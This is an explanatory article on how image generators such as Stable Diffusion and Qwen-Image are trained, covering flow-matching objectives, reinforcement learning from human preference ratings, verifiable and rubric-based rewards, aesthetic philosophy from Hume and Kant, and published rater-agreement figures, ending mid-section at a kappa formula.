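# Human Ratings as a Training Signal for Image Generators, Where No Objective Score Exists

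## How image generators are trained and what their training leaves open

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Google's Nano Banana, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers first train the generator on a very large collection of captioned images until its output resembles them. Many developers then train it further on human ratings. They show people pictures it has made, record which ones they prefer, and adjust it to make more like those. They use ratings because pictures have no objective score like the final score in a game of Go, which the rules determine regardless of what anyone thinks of the play.

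### From noise to picture

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for every pixel. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image takes about three million numbers. The leading generators are diffusion models or flow models. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), the notes for an MIT course, describes both as ways of converting noise into data in steps.

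Generation starts from pure noise. The program draws every number in the picture at random from a bell curve, which on a screen would look like television static. A neural network takes in the noisy picture, a number for how much noise remains, and the prompt in numerical form, and outputs a proposed change to every number in the picture. The program makes a small part of that change and runs the network again on the result. After dozens of rounds, the static has become an image. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) shows images that took 40 steps, and a slimmed-down version of the model that needs only 4. In practice, the steps run on a compressed version of the picture, in Qwen's case a sixteenth as long on each side, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels.

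In a flow model, all the randomness comes from the starting noise. A diffusion model also adds a little fresh noise as it generates the picture. Both kinds of model produce a different picture from the same prompt when the starting noise changes.

An image generator run four times on the prompt "a country road in an Impressionist style" might produce four very different pictures. Picture A shows an avenue of poplars at dusk, in short strokes of orange and violet. Picture B shows a lane under snow, nearly all grey and pale blue, with a single pair of cart tracks. Picture C shows a winding road, a field of poppies and a blazing sunset, all in vivid colours, and would have wide popular appeal. Picture D shows a road in the rain, painted in brushstrokes so broad that the road takes a moment to find. All four show a country road and are Impressionist in the ordinary sense, so the prompt doesn't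 determine which is best.

### The training objective

The network learns its directions from real images that the developers have deliberately spoiled. The program picks an image $x$ from the collection, together with its caption $c$, and draws static $\epsilon$ of the same size. It picks a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two, $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$. At $t = 0.1$ the result is a grainy photograph. At $t = 0.9$ hardly anything of the photograph is visible. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption, and has to output the difference $\epsilon - x$. Researchers call this difference the velocity, because it is the direction that leads from the image to the static and, in reverse, from the static back to the image. The training objective is the average squared error of that prediction:

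$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x) \big\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's output, $\theta$ is the set of its adjustable numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, static and values of $t$. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to reduce $L$. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective in this form.

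In other versions, the network predicts a different quantity. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an older version in which the network predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Other networks predict the clean image. The program already has $x_t$ and $t$, so it can convert any of these predictions into the others by simple arithmetic. For instance, the clean image is $x_t - t v$. *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) explains in general terms that all the versions can share one procedure for generating pictures after this conversion.

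Image generators take many small steps, even though they can predict the clean image from the start, because many training images could have produced the same noisy picture. According to *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), the best the network can do is average over the velocities compatible with its input.

In a toy case, every picture is a single pixel, and half the collection is black (−1) and half white (+1). Given pure static, the best prediction of the clean picture is 0, a grey that the collection does not contain, and one big jump would produce that grey every time. A short step moves the pixel only part of the way to grey. A pixel that started on the light side is now slightly more likely to have come from white than from black, so the next prediction is slightly closer to white, and later predictions move closer still until the pixel is white. *The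 Coupling Within* (2026) gives the same reason for the gradual procedure: even the best possible network has an error above zero.

### What resemblance leaves undecided

The formula uses only training images with their captions, static, and the network's own output. The error is smallest when the generator, run from fresh static, would produce pictures in the same proportions as the collection. The objective covers only this match. Holderrieth and Erives write that there is no single best image of a dog, only images that fit better or worse, and that the theory replaces the subjective question of how good an image is with the question of how likely it is under the data distribution.

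The generator made all four roads, so none of them has an original to compare it with. This kind of training never produces a finished picture. It uses single steps on corrupted real images, which takes little compute but also means that the objective never scores A, B, C or D.

The trained model does rank pictures implicitly, since some are more likely than others under the distribution it has learned, but this ranks them by how common each kind of picture is. If the collection holds more postcard sunsets than wet lanes, C will tend to rank above D, even if every person who looked at the two preferred D. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) notes that when researchers changed the objective to pursue likelihood more strictly, the images often got worse, which is evidence that likelihood and quality also differ in practice.

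Almost every image generator uses a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two resulting directions, typically by a factor of 4 or more. With a factor above 1, the output is no longer guaranteed to follow the distribution of the training images, and Holderrieth and Erives call the method a heuristic that is used mainly because its results are excellent. Developers were already giving up some resemblance to the training images to get pictures that fit their prompts better, and people judged that this was worthwhile by looking at the output.

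The choice of training images does bring some taste into ordinary training. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes 700,000 training steps at low resolution and 250,000 at higher resolutions, with a filter that selects visually appealing images once training reaches 1,024 pixels. About 10,000 more steps follow on images that the team filtered strictly and partly picked by hand for aesthetic quality. This selection is a coarse judgement about pictures. It can pull a generator towards good Impressionist landscapes and away from bad ones, but it does little to decide between A and D if the curators would have kept images like both. Xu and colleagues, working on the same generator, conclude that the denoising objective does not directly capture preferences about composition, texture, style or faithfulness to the prompt, and they use human feedback for these.

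### Reward, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The objective does not assign a score to the finished picture. In machine learning, such a score is called a reward, and training is designed to increase it.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each step, the program is in some state and takes an action. A policy, usually a neural network, determines the probability of each action in each state. A complete run is called a trajectory, and training shifts the policy so that trajectories with a high total reward become more probable. Black and colleagues showed how to fit image generation into this scheme. The state consists of the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished picture $x_0$ gets its score $r(x_0, c)$. Training aims to maximize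 the average score. This objective involves no training images, so the generator learns only from its own pictures and their scores.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually for a much shorter time and with smaller adjustments. (In Qwen's last 10,000 steps, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was a tenth of what it had been at the start.) Reinforcement learning for image generators is normally a form of fine-tuning, because a network with random settings produces meaningless images that people can't usefully compare. The generator before any training on human preferences is called the base model.

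The reward can come from a rule, a test or a person's judgement. A rule settles the outcome when one player wins at Go or an Atari game adds up its points. A test checks some property, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly or whether a picture contains the three apples that the prompt specified. People are far too slow to judge every picture that a training run produces, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of slides for a talk about language models, divides rewards in much the same way and calls the learned kind a proxy. Lambert says the proxy is used for goals that people can easily judge but would struggle to write down as an exact formula.

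Black and colleagues tested rewards from very different sources on the same generator. One was the size of the image file after compression, which a computer can measure exactly. Another was an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. For a third, a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) described the image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt.

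Sorting the four road pictures by file size would take less than a second and cause no dispute, but the order would be useless to someone choosing a picture for a wall. Comparing each picture with the prompt might catch one that had no road in it, but all four have one. Choosing between A and C therefore requires people's judgement, or a prediction of it.

### From backflips to pictures

Learning a reward from human comparisons comes from work on simulated robots and video games. Lambert traces it to TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it to modern neural networks. Raters watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or skipped the pair if they could not compare them. A network learned a reward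 that fitted these choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. Raters kept judging new clips as training changed the agent's behaviour. The agent needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment.

The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and the robot trained on it managed the flip, but less elegantly.

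Most of the experiments, however, used tasks that already had a score. The researchers hid the score from the agent, trained the agent on human choices, and then used the hidden score to measure how well this had worked. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro it did better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because the raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

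This is reasonably good evidence that human choices can stand in for a score. But it comes from cases where the choices could be checked against a score, and no score exists for the four roads.

Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019, and several groups applied it to images in 2023. For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people mark about 27,000 Stable Diffusion pictures as good or bad matches for their prompts. The prompts were simple ones like "two green dogs in a city", so it was fairly clear whether a picture matched. People marked 70% of the base model's pictures as good when the prompt tested colour, but only 34% when it tested counting. The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune the generator, which then followed prompts noticeably better but produced images of slightly lower quality.

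Good-or-bad labels suited those prompts, but Lee and colleagues expected rankings to work better for artistic or open-ended ones. For the country road, for example, raters would have labeled all four pictures "good", which would have given the reward model no information about how they differ.

Two months later, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a reward model that did learn from rankings. For *ImageReward*, they had trained annotators rank between four and nine images for each prompt, using prompts from real users, which yielded nearly 137,000 pairwise comparisons. They argued for this approach partly on the grounds that the image data used in ordinary training is noisy and does not match what users request. By 2026, training on human preferences had become a regular stage in building large generators. Qwen-Image-2.0 goes through it after ordinary training, with separate reward models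 for beauty, match with the prompt and portrait quality.

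## What an objective score is, and which parts of a picture have one

A score is objective when it meets three conditions. First, a rule determines it, so two people who apply the rule correctly get the same result whatever they think of the output. Second, people can compute it for any output, including one that nobody has seen before. Third, a higher score always means the output is closer to what was wanted. The usual problem with scores for pictures is that they meet the first two conditions but not the third.

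### From Go to beauty

A finished game of Go meets all three conditions. The rules specify how to count the board, anyone can count any finished game, and the count measures exactly what a developer who wants a winning program is after. The last condition depends on the developer's purpose, since someone who wanted games that teach beginners could not get them by training on wins.

The spelling of text inside a picture comes close. Suppose the prompt asks for a shop sign with the word "BAKERY". *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which brought reinforcement learning to flow models, uses the reward

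$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters in the requested text and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the text in the picture into the requested text. A sign with "BAKRY" lacks one letter out of six and earns about 0.83. The rule is exact once the letters are known, but a text-recognition program has to read them first, and it can misread an ornate or half-hidden letter.

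A text-accuracy score is better at checking spelling than at reflecting what people want, because a picture with a correctly spelled sign gets full marks even if the rest of it is ruined. In *Flow-GRPO*'s experiments, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward alone raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.93, while an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 3.66. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model prevented nearly all of that loss in quality.

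Object counts have an equally simple formula, $r = 1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, which compares the number of objects in the picture with the number requested. A picture with three giraffes instead of the requested four scores 0.75. But the formula doesn't specify what to count, such as whether to include a giraffe's reflection in a pond or a car that is nine-tenths hidden behind a bus.

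Counting fingers is a similar but harder problem. The rule "five fingers on each hand" is clear, but it is wrong for a fist, a hand in a pocket, a hand around a mug and many cartoon characters. People want a hand that looks right from the viewer's angle, and five visible fingers are only the most common sign of one. A generator trained on the count could learn to draw every hand with its fingers spread toward the viewer, or to leave hands out if pictures without them can't lose points.

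No rule defines faithfulness to a style. Art historians can list typical features of Impressionism, such as visible strokes and the colours of outdoor light, but no number of strokes makes a picture Impressionist. A developer can still train a classifier on labelled paintings and use it to score any picture, but that score depends on the labels, which are informed opinions. Training on such a score would favour the most typical Impressionist road, perhaps the avenue of poplars (A), over the rainy one in which a viewer needs a moment to find the road (D).

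Beauty doesn't even have a list of typical features that most people would accept, but a predictor trained on ratings will still give every picture a beauty score. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), an automatic testing system, ranks generators separately for match with the prompt, technical quality and beauty. It advises more caution with the beauty ranking, because that ranking depends on the evaluator and on what the evaluator learned from.

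Only some parts of a picture therefore have an objective score. Some parts of a prompt, such as a written word or a number of giraffes, are checkable requirements. A program can test whether the picture fulfils them. As we move from Go towards beauty, the match between score and goal is the first thing to fail. It already fails for the spelling check, where the rule is still exact and the computation nearly exact, because the checkable requirements are only part of what the person wanted and the rest of the picture doesn't affect the score.

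### How a requirement becomes a reward

Researchers call rewards of this kind verifiable. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025), for example, classifies object and text checks as verifiable rewards and treats models of human preference as an alternative.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), the best-known set of object checks, uses 553 prompts built from templates, such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector, a network that draws a box around each thing it recognises and gives it a confidence score, searches the picture for the requested objects. For counting prompts, the program keeps only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.9, because the detector finds too many objects at the usual threshold of 0.3. To check position, it compares the centres of two boxes. To check colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background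 with grey, and has a second network choose from a list of colour names. The picture passes only if it matches every part of the prompt.

Each of these steps uses an estimate where the definition requires a rule. In 2023 the estimates were good. On 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88% of the time. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer generators with more than 23,000 human judgements. People accepted 93.1% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while GenEval accepted 75.4%. The detector was trained on photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it mistook a newer generator's dining table for a bench. In a similar check described in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of 227 pictures GenEval had rejected met the prompt.

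*DynEval* (2026) notes that GenEval also errs in the other direction, often giving high scores to distorted images that people rate low. The developers of the generator *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) stopped using GenEval as a main test because its scores were too far from human preference. When GenEval rejects a good table, it has computed the score wrongly, and a better detector would fix that. But even a detector that found tables perfectly would pass a distorted one, because GenEval doesn't test for distortion.

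Training can push these scores close to their maximum. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a GenEval score of 0.97 and a text accuracy of 0.95. It is less clear how much the generator improves at other tasks. *Flow-GRPO* reports that training on two to four objects raised accuracy on five or six objects from 0.13 to 0.48, so the generator had learned something general about number. In *Getting Space Right*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on GenEval's reward, and its average over seven scores from other tests fell from 78.4 to 51.9. The results may differ because of how intensively the models were trained, since Tan and colleagues describe a decline that eventually leaves the generator worse than the base model.

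Better checks help. A machine judge, meaning a general vision-language model that stands in for a person, can answer questions that a box detector can't. Tan and colleagues split the prompt "A palm tree is closer to the camera than a blue beach umbrella" into three checks: both objects are there, the umbrella is blue, and the tree is nearer. Their judge can use a depth-estimating program for the last one. Training on this judge's verdicts, and also using different training prompts, brought the average to 81.9.

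### One prompt worked through

A list of such questions is called a rubric. Kamath and colleagues use prompts like "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which has seven parts: four, white, bicycles, in front of, three, plastic, cows. The machine judge gets one question for each part, and the program records the probability the judge assigns to the right answer.

Suppose a picture is correct except that it has five bicycles instead of four. The judge might give 0.95 for six of the parts and 0.10 for "four". The ordinary average is then 0.83. The geometric mean, which is the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together, is 0.69, because a single low score lowers it more. Under GenEval's all-or-nothing scoring the picture gets 0. Kamath and colleagues recommend the geometric mean for judging whole prompts, and it agreed best with human verdicts in their tests. But someone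 still has to decide how much a fifth bicycle should lower the score, since nothing about bicycles determines it, and that decision changes what the generator learns.

All four road pictures would pass a rubric made from their prompt in this way. Separating them would require more questions, which the prompt doesn't supply.

The criteria can come from a language model or from people. In *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini proposes criteria for each prompt, keeps the ten it ranks most important, and marks each picture 0 or 1 on every one. The reward is the mean of these marks, and developers can steer it by editing the categories in the model's instructions. In *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026), one annotator proposes five criteria for a prompt and a pair of images, and others add, delete or change items until three in a row want no further change. The resulting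 criteria depend on the use of the picture, such as readable text and layout for a design or a character's expression for a story illustration.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, infer the questions from choices that people have already made. They start with 256 pairs of images in which a person preferred one. A vision-language model explains each preference and turns the explanation into general rules. A machine judge then estimates, for every image and every rule, the probability that the image satisfies the rule. A regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices and sets most of them to zero, and the pairs that it still gets wrong are the source of new rules for the next round. About 20 rules survive. The reward for a picture $x_0$ and a prompt $c$ is

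$$r(x_0, c) = \sum_j w_j \, P(\text{yes} \mid \text{rule}_j, x_0, c)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$. With a small open model as judge, the rules picked the image that people preferred in 62.5% of pairs from an outside test, and with Gemini 3 Flash in 71.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The rules capture a real part of what people like, and a large part remains outside them.

In one of the learned lists, the heaviest rule, with a weight of 1.52, favours sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere, and another, at 1.05, favours sharp images with fine detail. The blazing sunset (C) would probably do well on these rules, and the broad brushstrokes of D badly. A rule with a weight of 0.76 puts composition and atmosphere above correct text and object counts when the picture is much more beautiful. The opposite rule, against leaving out requested objects for the sake of an appealing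 scene, has a weight of only 0.02. This doesn't prove that people hardly minded missing objects, because another rule, at 0.50, covers nearly the same ground and this kind of regression shrinks duplicates. Still, the list implies how much accuracy should be given up for beauty, and that trade-off came from the people whose choices went into it. A list learned from another collection of preferences has different rules at the top.

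A program can apply the whole rubric without asking anyone, but the rubric's contents came from somebody's preferences. Developers who combine the rubric with a learned preference score have to set one more weight to balance the two.

### Costly, noisy and personal scores

The claim that beauty has no objective score is stronger than the claim that a score is expensive to obtain. There is a definite answer to which of two posters sells more concert tickets, but finding it takes a trial with real customers. Having people count bicycles for a benchmark is also expensive, but the correct count doesn't depend on their taste.

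Other scores are noisy. When Kamath and colleagues asked three people about each GenEval picture, all three agreed in 85.1% of cases. If people disagree about the number of bicycles in a picture, someone has probably miscounted, and asking more people will settle it. Asking more people about A and C would also settle what percentage prefer each, but even if 62% preferred C, it would remain an open question whether C is the better picture.

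A score can also differ from person to person and still be definite for each of them, like shoe size. If everyone had a fixed private ranking of the four roads, "which is best?" would have a definite answer once we added "for whom?" Differences of taste between people and between groups are real, and they account for part of the difficulty. But people argue about pictures in a way they don't argue about shoe sizes, and they sometimes look again and decide that they were wrong the first time. If a judgement of beauty can be mistaken, there must be something for it to be mistaken about, even if there is no rule for judging it.

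### Hume and Kant on whether a rating can be correct

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) accepts that beauty is a feeling in the viewer, but denies that all such feelings are equally good guides. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume uses the story to show that some people perceive what others miss. For him, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who have sound sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

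On this account, a rating can be wrong. A rater who hurries, or who has never looked at an Impressionist painting, may pick C because it is bright, and better judges would correct the choice. It would still be wrong if a large majority of such raters agreed on it. Hume also allows for blameless differences that come from temperament or from the customs of an age and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at either age, and a choice between the dusk of A and the snow of B could well be a difference of this kind.

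The judges are hard to identify. If we recognise them by their liking for good pictures, we must already know which pictures are good. Hume answers that practice and freedom from prejudice are matters of fact, which we can establish separately. That works for perception, because we can test whether a taster notices the iron. It works less well for showing that people who notice more also judge better, because we have no evidence like the key in the cask to confirm it. Rating projects face a practical version of this problem. Qian and colleagues, for instance, admit only annotators who pass a consistency screening. Consistency is useful, but consistent raters can still share a prejudice.

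Immanuel Kant rejects the idea that beauty can be proved. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he writes that "there can be no objective rule of taste" (translation quoted in *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty*, Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). We classify a thing as a road by applying a concept to it, but according to Kant, no concept settles whether it is beautiful. To find it beautiful is to feel pleasure in the free play of imagination and understanding, and nobody can feel that pleasure for someone else. If a hundred people praise a poem I don't enjoy, they may make me doubt my taste, but they can't prove to me that the poem is beautiful.

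According to Kant, a person who likes a certain wine should say that it is agreeable "to me", whereas a person who calls a picture beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree. Kant thinks this claim is legitimate because all people share the mental powers used to judge beauty. A rating of beauty can therefore be mistaken, for example when the rater confuses the charm of bright colours with beauty, but no one could prove the mistake by citing a rule or taking a vote.

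The weak point is the step from shared powers to shared responses. Everyone needs imagination and understanding to recognise any object. If their ordinary cooperation were enough for beauty, every recognisable object would be beautiful. If beauty requires some special cooperation, the same picture may not produce it in everyone, even though everyone has both powers. One viewer may feel it in front of D and another may never feel it, though there is nothing wrong with either of them.

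Liu and colleagues quote Kant in support of scoring pictures partly by comparison. They then train a model to judge pictures, with one reward for ordering them correctly and another that is highest when the model's grade equals the mean opinion score, the average of many people's grades. Their training treats this average as the ground truth. Kant would not accept a vote as proof of beauty, and Hume would first want to know who the raters were. But the average is still a fact about those raters, and a network can learn to predict it.

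## What a human rating measures and how far raters agree

A rating records how particular people answered a particular question about particular pictures. Their answer can change if they are asked a different question or see a different picture beside the one they are judging. Rating datasets differ a good deal in both respects, so their published agreement figures should be interpreted with some care.

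### Grades, rankings and choices

A grade places one picture on a scale, usually of five or seven points. To grade the rainy road (D), a rater needs their own idea of what a 4 looks like and has to apply it consistently over hundreds of pictures.

In a full ranking, a rater puts all the pictures for one prompt in order. This yields many comparisons for little work, because $k$ pictures form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is six for the four roads and 36 for nine pictures. But a rater who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, even if they would not have picked A when shown only those two.

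In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses between two pictures and needs neither a rating scale nor an overview of the other pictures. Some projects let raters declare a tie, and others force a decision. The choices rank the pictures but don't measure how good each one is, so if a generator made four ugly pictures of a road, one would still win.

### How ImageReward collected its ratings

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues combined grades with rankings and published their instructions in full. They used an algorithm to pick 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts and the pictures made from them. A data-labelling company supplied the raters, who studied the instructions and took a test. The team rejected people whose answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and the other raters.

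For each prompt, the rater first chose a category, such as people or outdoor scenes, and flagged the prompt if it was unclear or harmful. The rater then graded each picture separately from 1 to 7 on alignment (how well it matches the prompt), fidelity (whether things have the right shape and the picture is free of errors) and overall satisfaction. Raters ticked boxes for sexual or violent content and for psychological discomfort instead of grading harmlessness. They also had boxes for blur and malformed bodies, and ticked the one for malformed bodies on about 21% of pictures.

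Finally, the rater ranked all the pictures by dragging them into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two pictures in a slot. Someone with nine pictures therefore had to declare at least four ties. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the rater's own grades, which keeps the data consistent but means that the ranking is not independent of the grades. A rater who had given C a 6 and D a 5, but preferred D on seeing them together, had to go back and change the grades.

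The instructions also covered conflicts between the criteria. For most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness outweigh alignment, unless one picture matches the text clearly better and is only slightly worse in the other respects. ImageReward's rankings therefore partly reflect a trade-off that the researchers chose, and the same raters might have made a different one without these instructions.

Inspectors checked each annotation and sent invalid ones to another rater. After two months the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 compared pairs. Only one person ranked the pictures for each prompt, so we can't tell from the main dataset whether a second person would have agreed. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using several raters per prompt in future.

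### Votes by people who wanted the picture

Other projects collect ratings from people who are using a generator for their own purposes. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app in which the user types a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. A new picture then replaces the rejected one, and the process repeats until the user changes the prompt. The team had also tried showing two or four pictures without allowing ties, but two pictures with ties gave the most engagement and the best agreement between raters. The app gathered 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users.

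These users know what they were hoping for, which a hired rater can only guess from the prompt. Someone who asked for a country road in an Impressionist style may have had a winter card in mind and will pick the snowy lane (B) for a reason that no one else can see. When friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0%, where random guessing scored 56.8%. (Chance is above 50% because the scoring gives credit for ties.)

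The drawback is a loss of control over the users, who receive no training. The Pick-a-Pic team could only watch the logs and ban people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once. The comparisons are also unevenly spread across prompts. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), prompts that occur more than 50 times make up 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts but supply 34.9% of its comparisons.

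Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers to the same prompt, collects live votes on a larger scale. The news item *LMSYS Arena Expands Preference-Based Reward Modeling to Multimodal Domains* reports that Arena's operators trained an image reward model on more than three million pairs.

### Grades and choices from the same experts

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected both grades and pairwise choices from the same people on the same paintings, so that differences between the two formats would not come from different raters or pictures. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with 50 paintings and five specialists in each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). The specialists graded every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic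 conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in the category on the same five points, with ties allowed.

The main measure of agreement was Kendall's $W$, which compares whole rankings. For $m$ raters and $n$ pictures, add up the ranks that each picture received. If the raters agree, some pictures collect very low sums and others very high ones. If they don't, the sums bunch together. With $R_i$ for the sum of picture $i$ and $\bar R$ for the average sum,

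$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

$W$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the sums are all equal.

Suppose three people rank four pictures of roads A-B-C-D, A-C-B-D and C-A-B-D. The ranks add up to 4 for A, 8 for B, 6 for C and 12 for D, and the average of these sums is 7.5. The squared differences from the average add up to 35, and the maximum for three raters and four pictures is 45, so $W$ is 35/45, or about 0.78. All three put D last, but they don't agree on which picture is best.

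Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's choices into a ranking using Elo, the chess system that moves a player's score up or down after every game. Averaged over the 15 combinations of category and criterion, $W$ was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for grades. The average correlation between two experts' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.74 for choices and 0.62 for grades.

The experts used the scale very differently. One gave an average grade of 2.30 and another 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. The gap in $W$ likely arises because five grades are too few for 50 paintings, and because an expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s hardly separates the paintings within each group. Strictness alone can't explain it, because $W$ depends only on the order of the paintings, and a uniformly harsh grader produces the same order as a mild one. The advantage of choices held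 up when the researchers compared equal numbers of judgements. When they turned the grades into choices on the same 612 pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of the pairs, against 42.4% when the experts had compared the paintings directly.

This is good evidence that choices are the more consistent format, at least for experts who judge real paintings by explicit criteria. It is still unclear whether the gap is as large for ordinary raters and generated pictures. Choices also took up about 108 of the 115 hours that the experts spent. Grades were still useful because they gave an absolute level of quality, which choices lack. Zhao and colleagues used the choices to order the paintings and set the scale with paintings whose grades the experts agreed on.

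### The published agreement figures

Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pictures, and most training data lacks these repeated judgments. In HPD v2, the dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2*, each of the 107,515 groups of four pictures meant for training had only one rater, who ranked the pictures. For the test set, ten raters ranked the pictures in each of 400 groups.

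For its successor, HPD v3, 9 to 19 raters compared each pair of images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. In the question, printed in the paper's supplement, raters were told to consider fine detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and not to judge only by how well an image matched the text.

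For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons to test reward models. Three professional raters judged each pair on a seven-point scale, from preferring one answer to preferring the other. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports three annotators' choices on the same 400 pairs of generated images.

| Source | Whose answers the figure compares | Agreement |
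|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (Xu and colleagues) | Two hired raters, on 778 pairs from 40 separate prompts | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | Two of the researchers, on the same pairs | 71.2% |
| Pick-a-Pic (Kirstain and colleagues) | An outsider and the user who wrote the prompt | 68.0% |
| HPD v2 (Wu and colleagues) | Two raters | 78.1% |
| HPD v2 | One rater and the raters' average ranking | 85.0% |
| HPD v3 (Ma and colleagues) | The 9 to 19 raters of a pair with one another | 76.5% |
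| *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu and colleagues) | Three raters, on image pairs that passed a filter | 95.3% |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | Two annotators, where neither declared a tie | 83.8% |

The 95.3% comes from pairs selected to have clear answers. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it guarantees a high figure, so the result doesn't show that people nearly always agree about pictures. Hu and colleagues first discarded pairs on which nine machine judges were almost unanimous, since these were too easy to be a useful test. After collecting human ratings, they also discarded pairs on which the raters were far apart, the average was close to the middle of the scale, or the majority vote was tied. About half the pairs remained.

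Differences between the pictures, rather than the raters, probably account for much of the gap in agreement between ImageReward and HPD v2. ImageReward's pictures came from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion output. HPD v2's test pictures came from nine generators of very uneven quality, and Wu and colleagues broke agreement down by which two generators had made the pictures. Agreement was 93.1% between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but 65.2% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, almost exactly ImageReward's figure. People agree much more about large differences in quality than about small ones. The four roads come from a single generator, so agreement about them would probably be at the lower end.

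Two of the published numbers are hard to use. The first is the 76.5% that Ma and colleagues call "convergence" and define only loosely. On the same measure they give HPD v2 59.9%, well below the 78.1% that Wu and colleagues report for it, so the two papers must be measuring different things. The second is the 53.9% that ImageReward gives for how often a hired rater agreed with the majority of hired raters. These raters agreed with each other more often than that, although people should normally match their own group's majority at least as often as they match each other. The paper doesn't explain why.

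Percentages also include agreement by luck. Two people who flip coins between two pictures agree half the time. The statistic $\kappa$ (kappa) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

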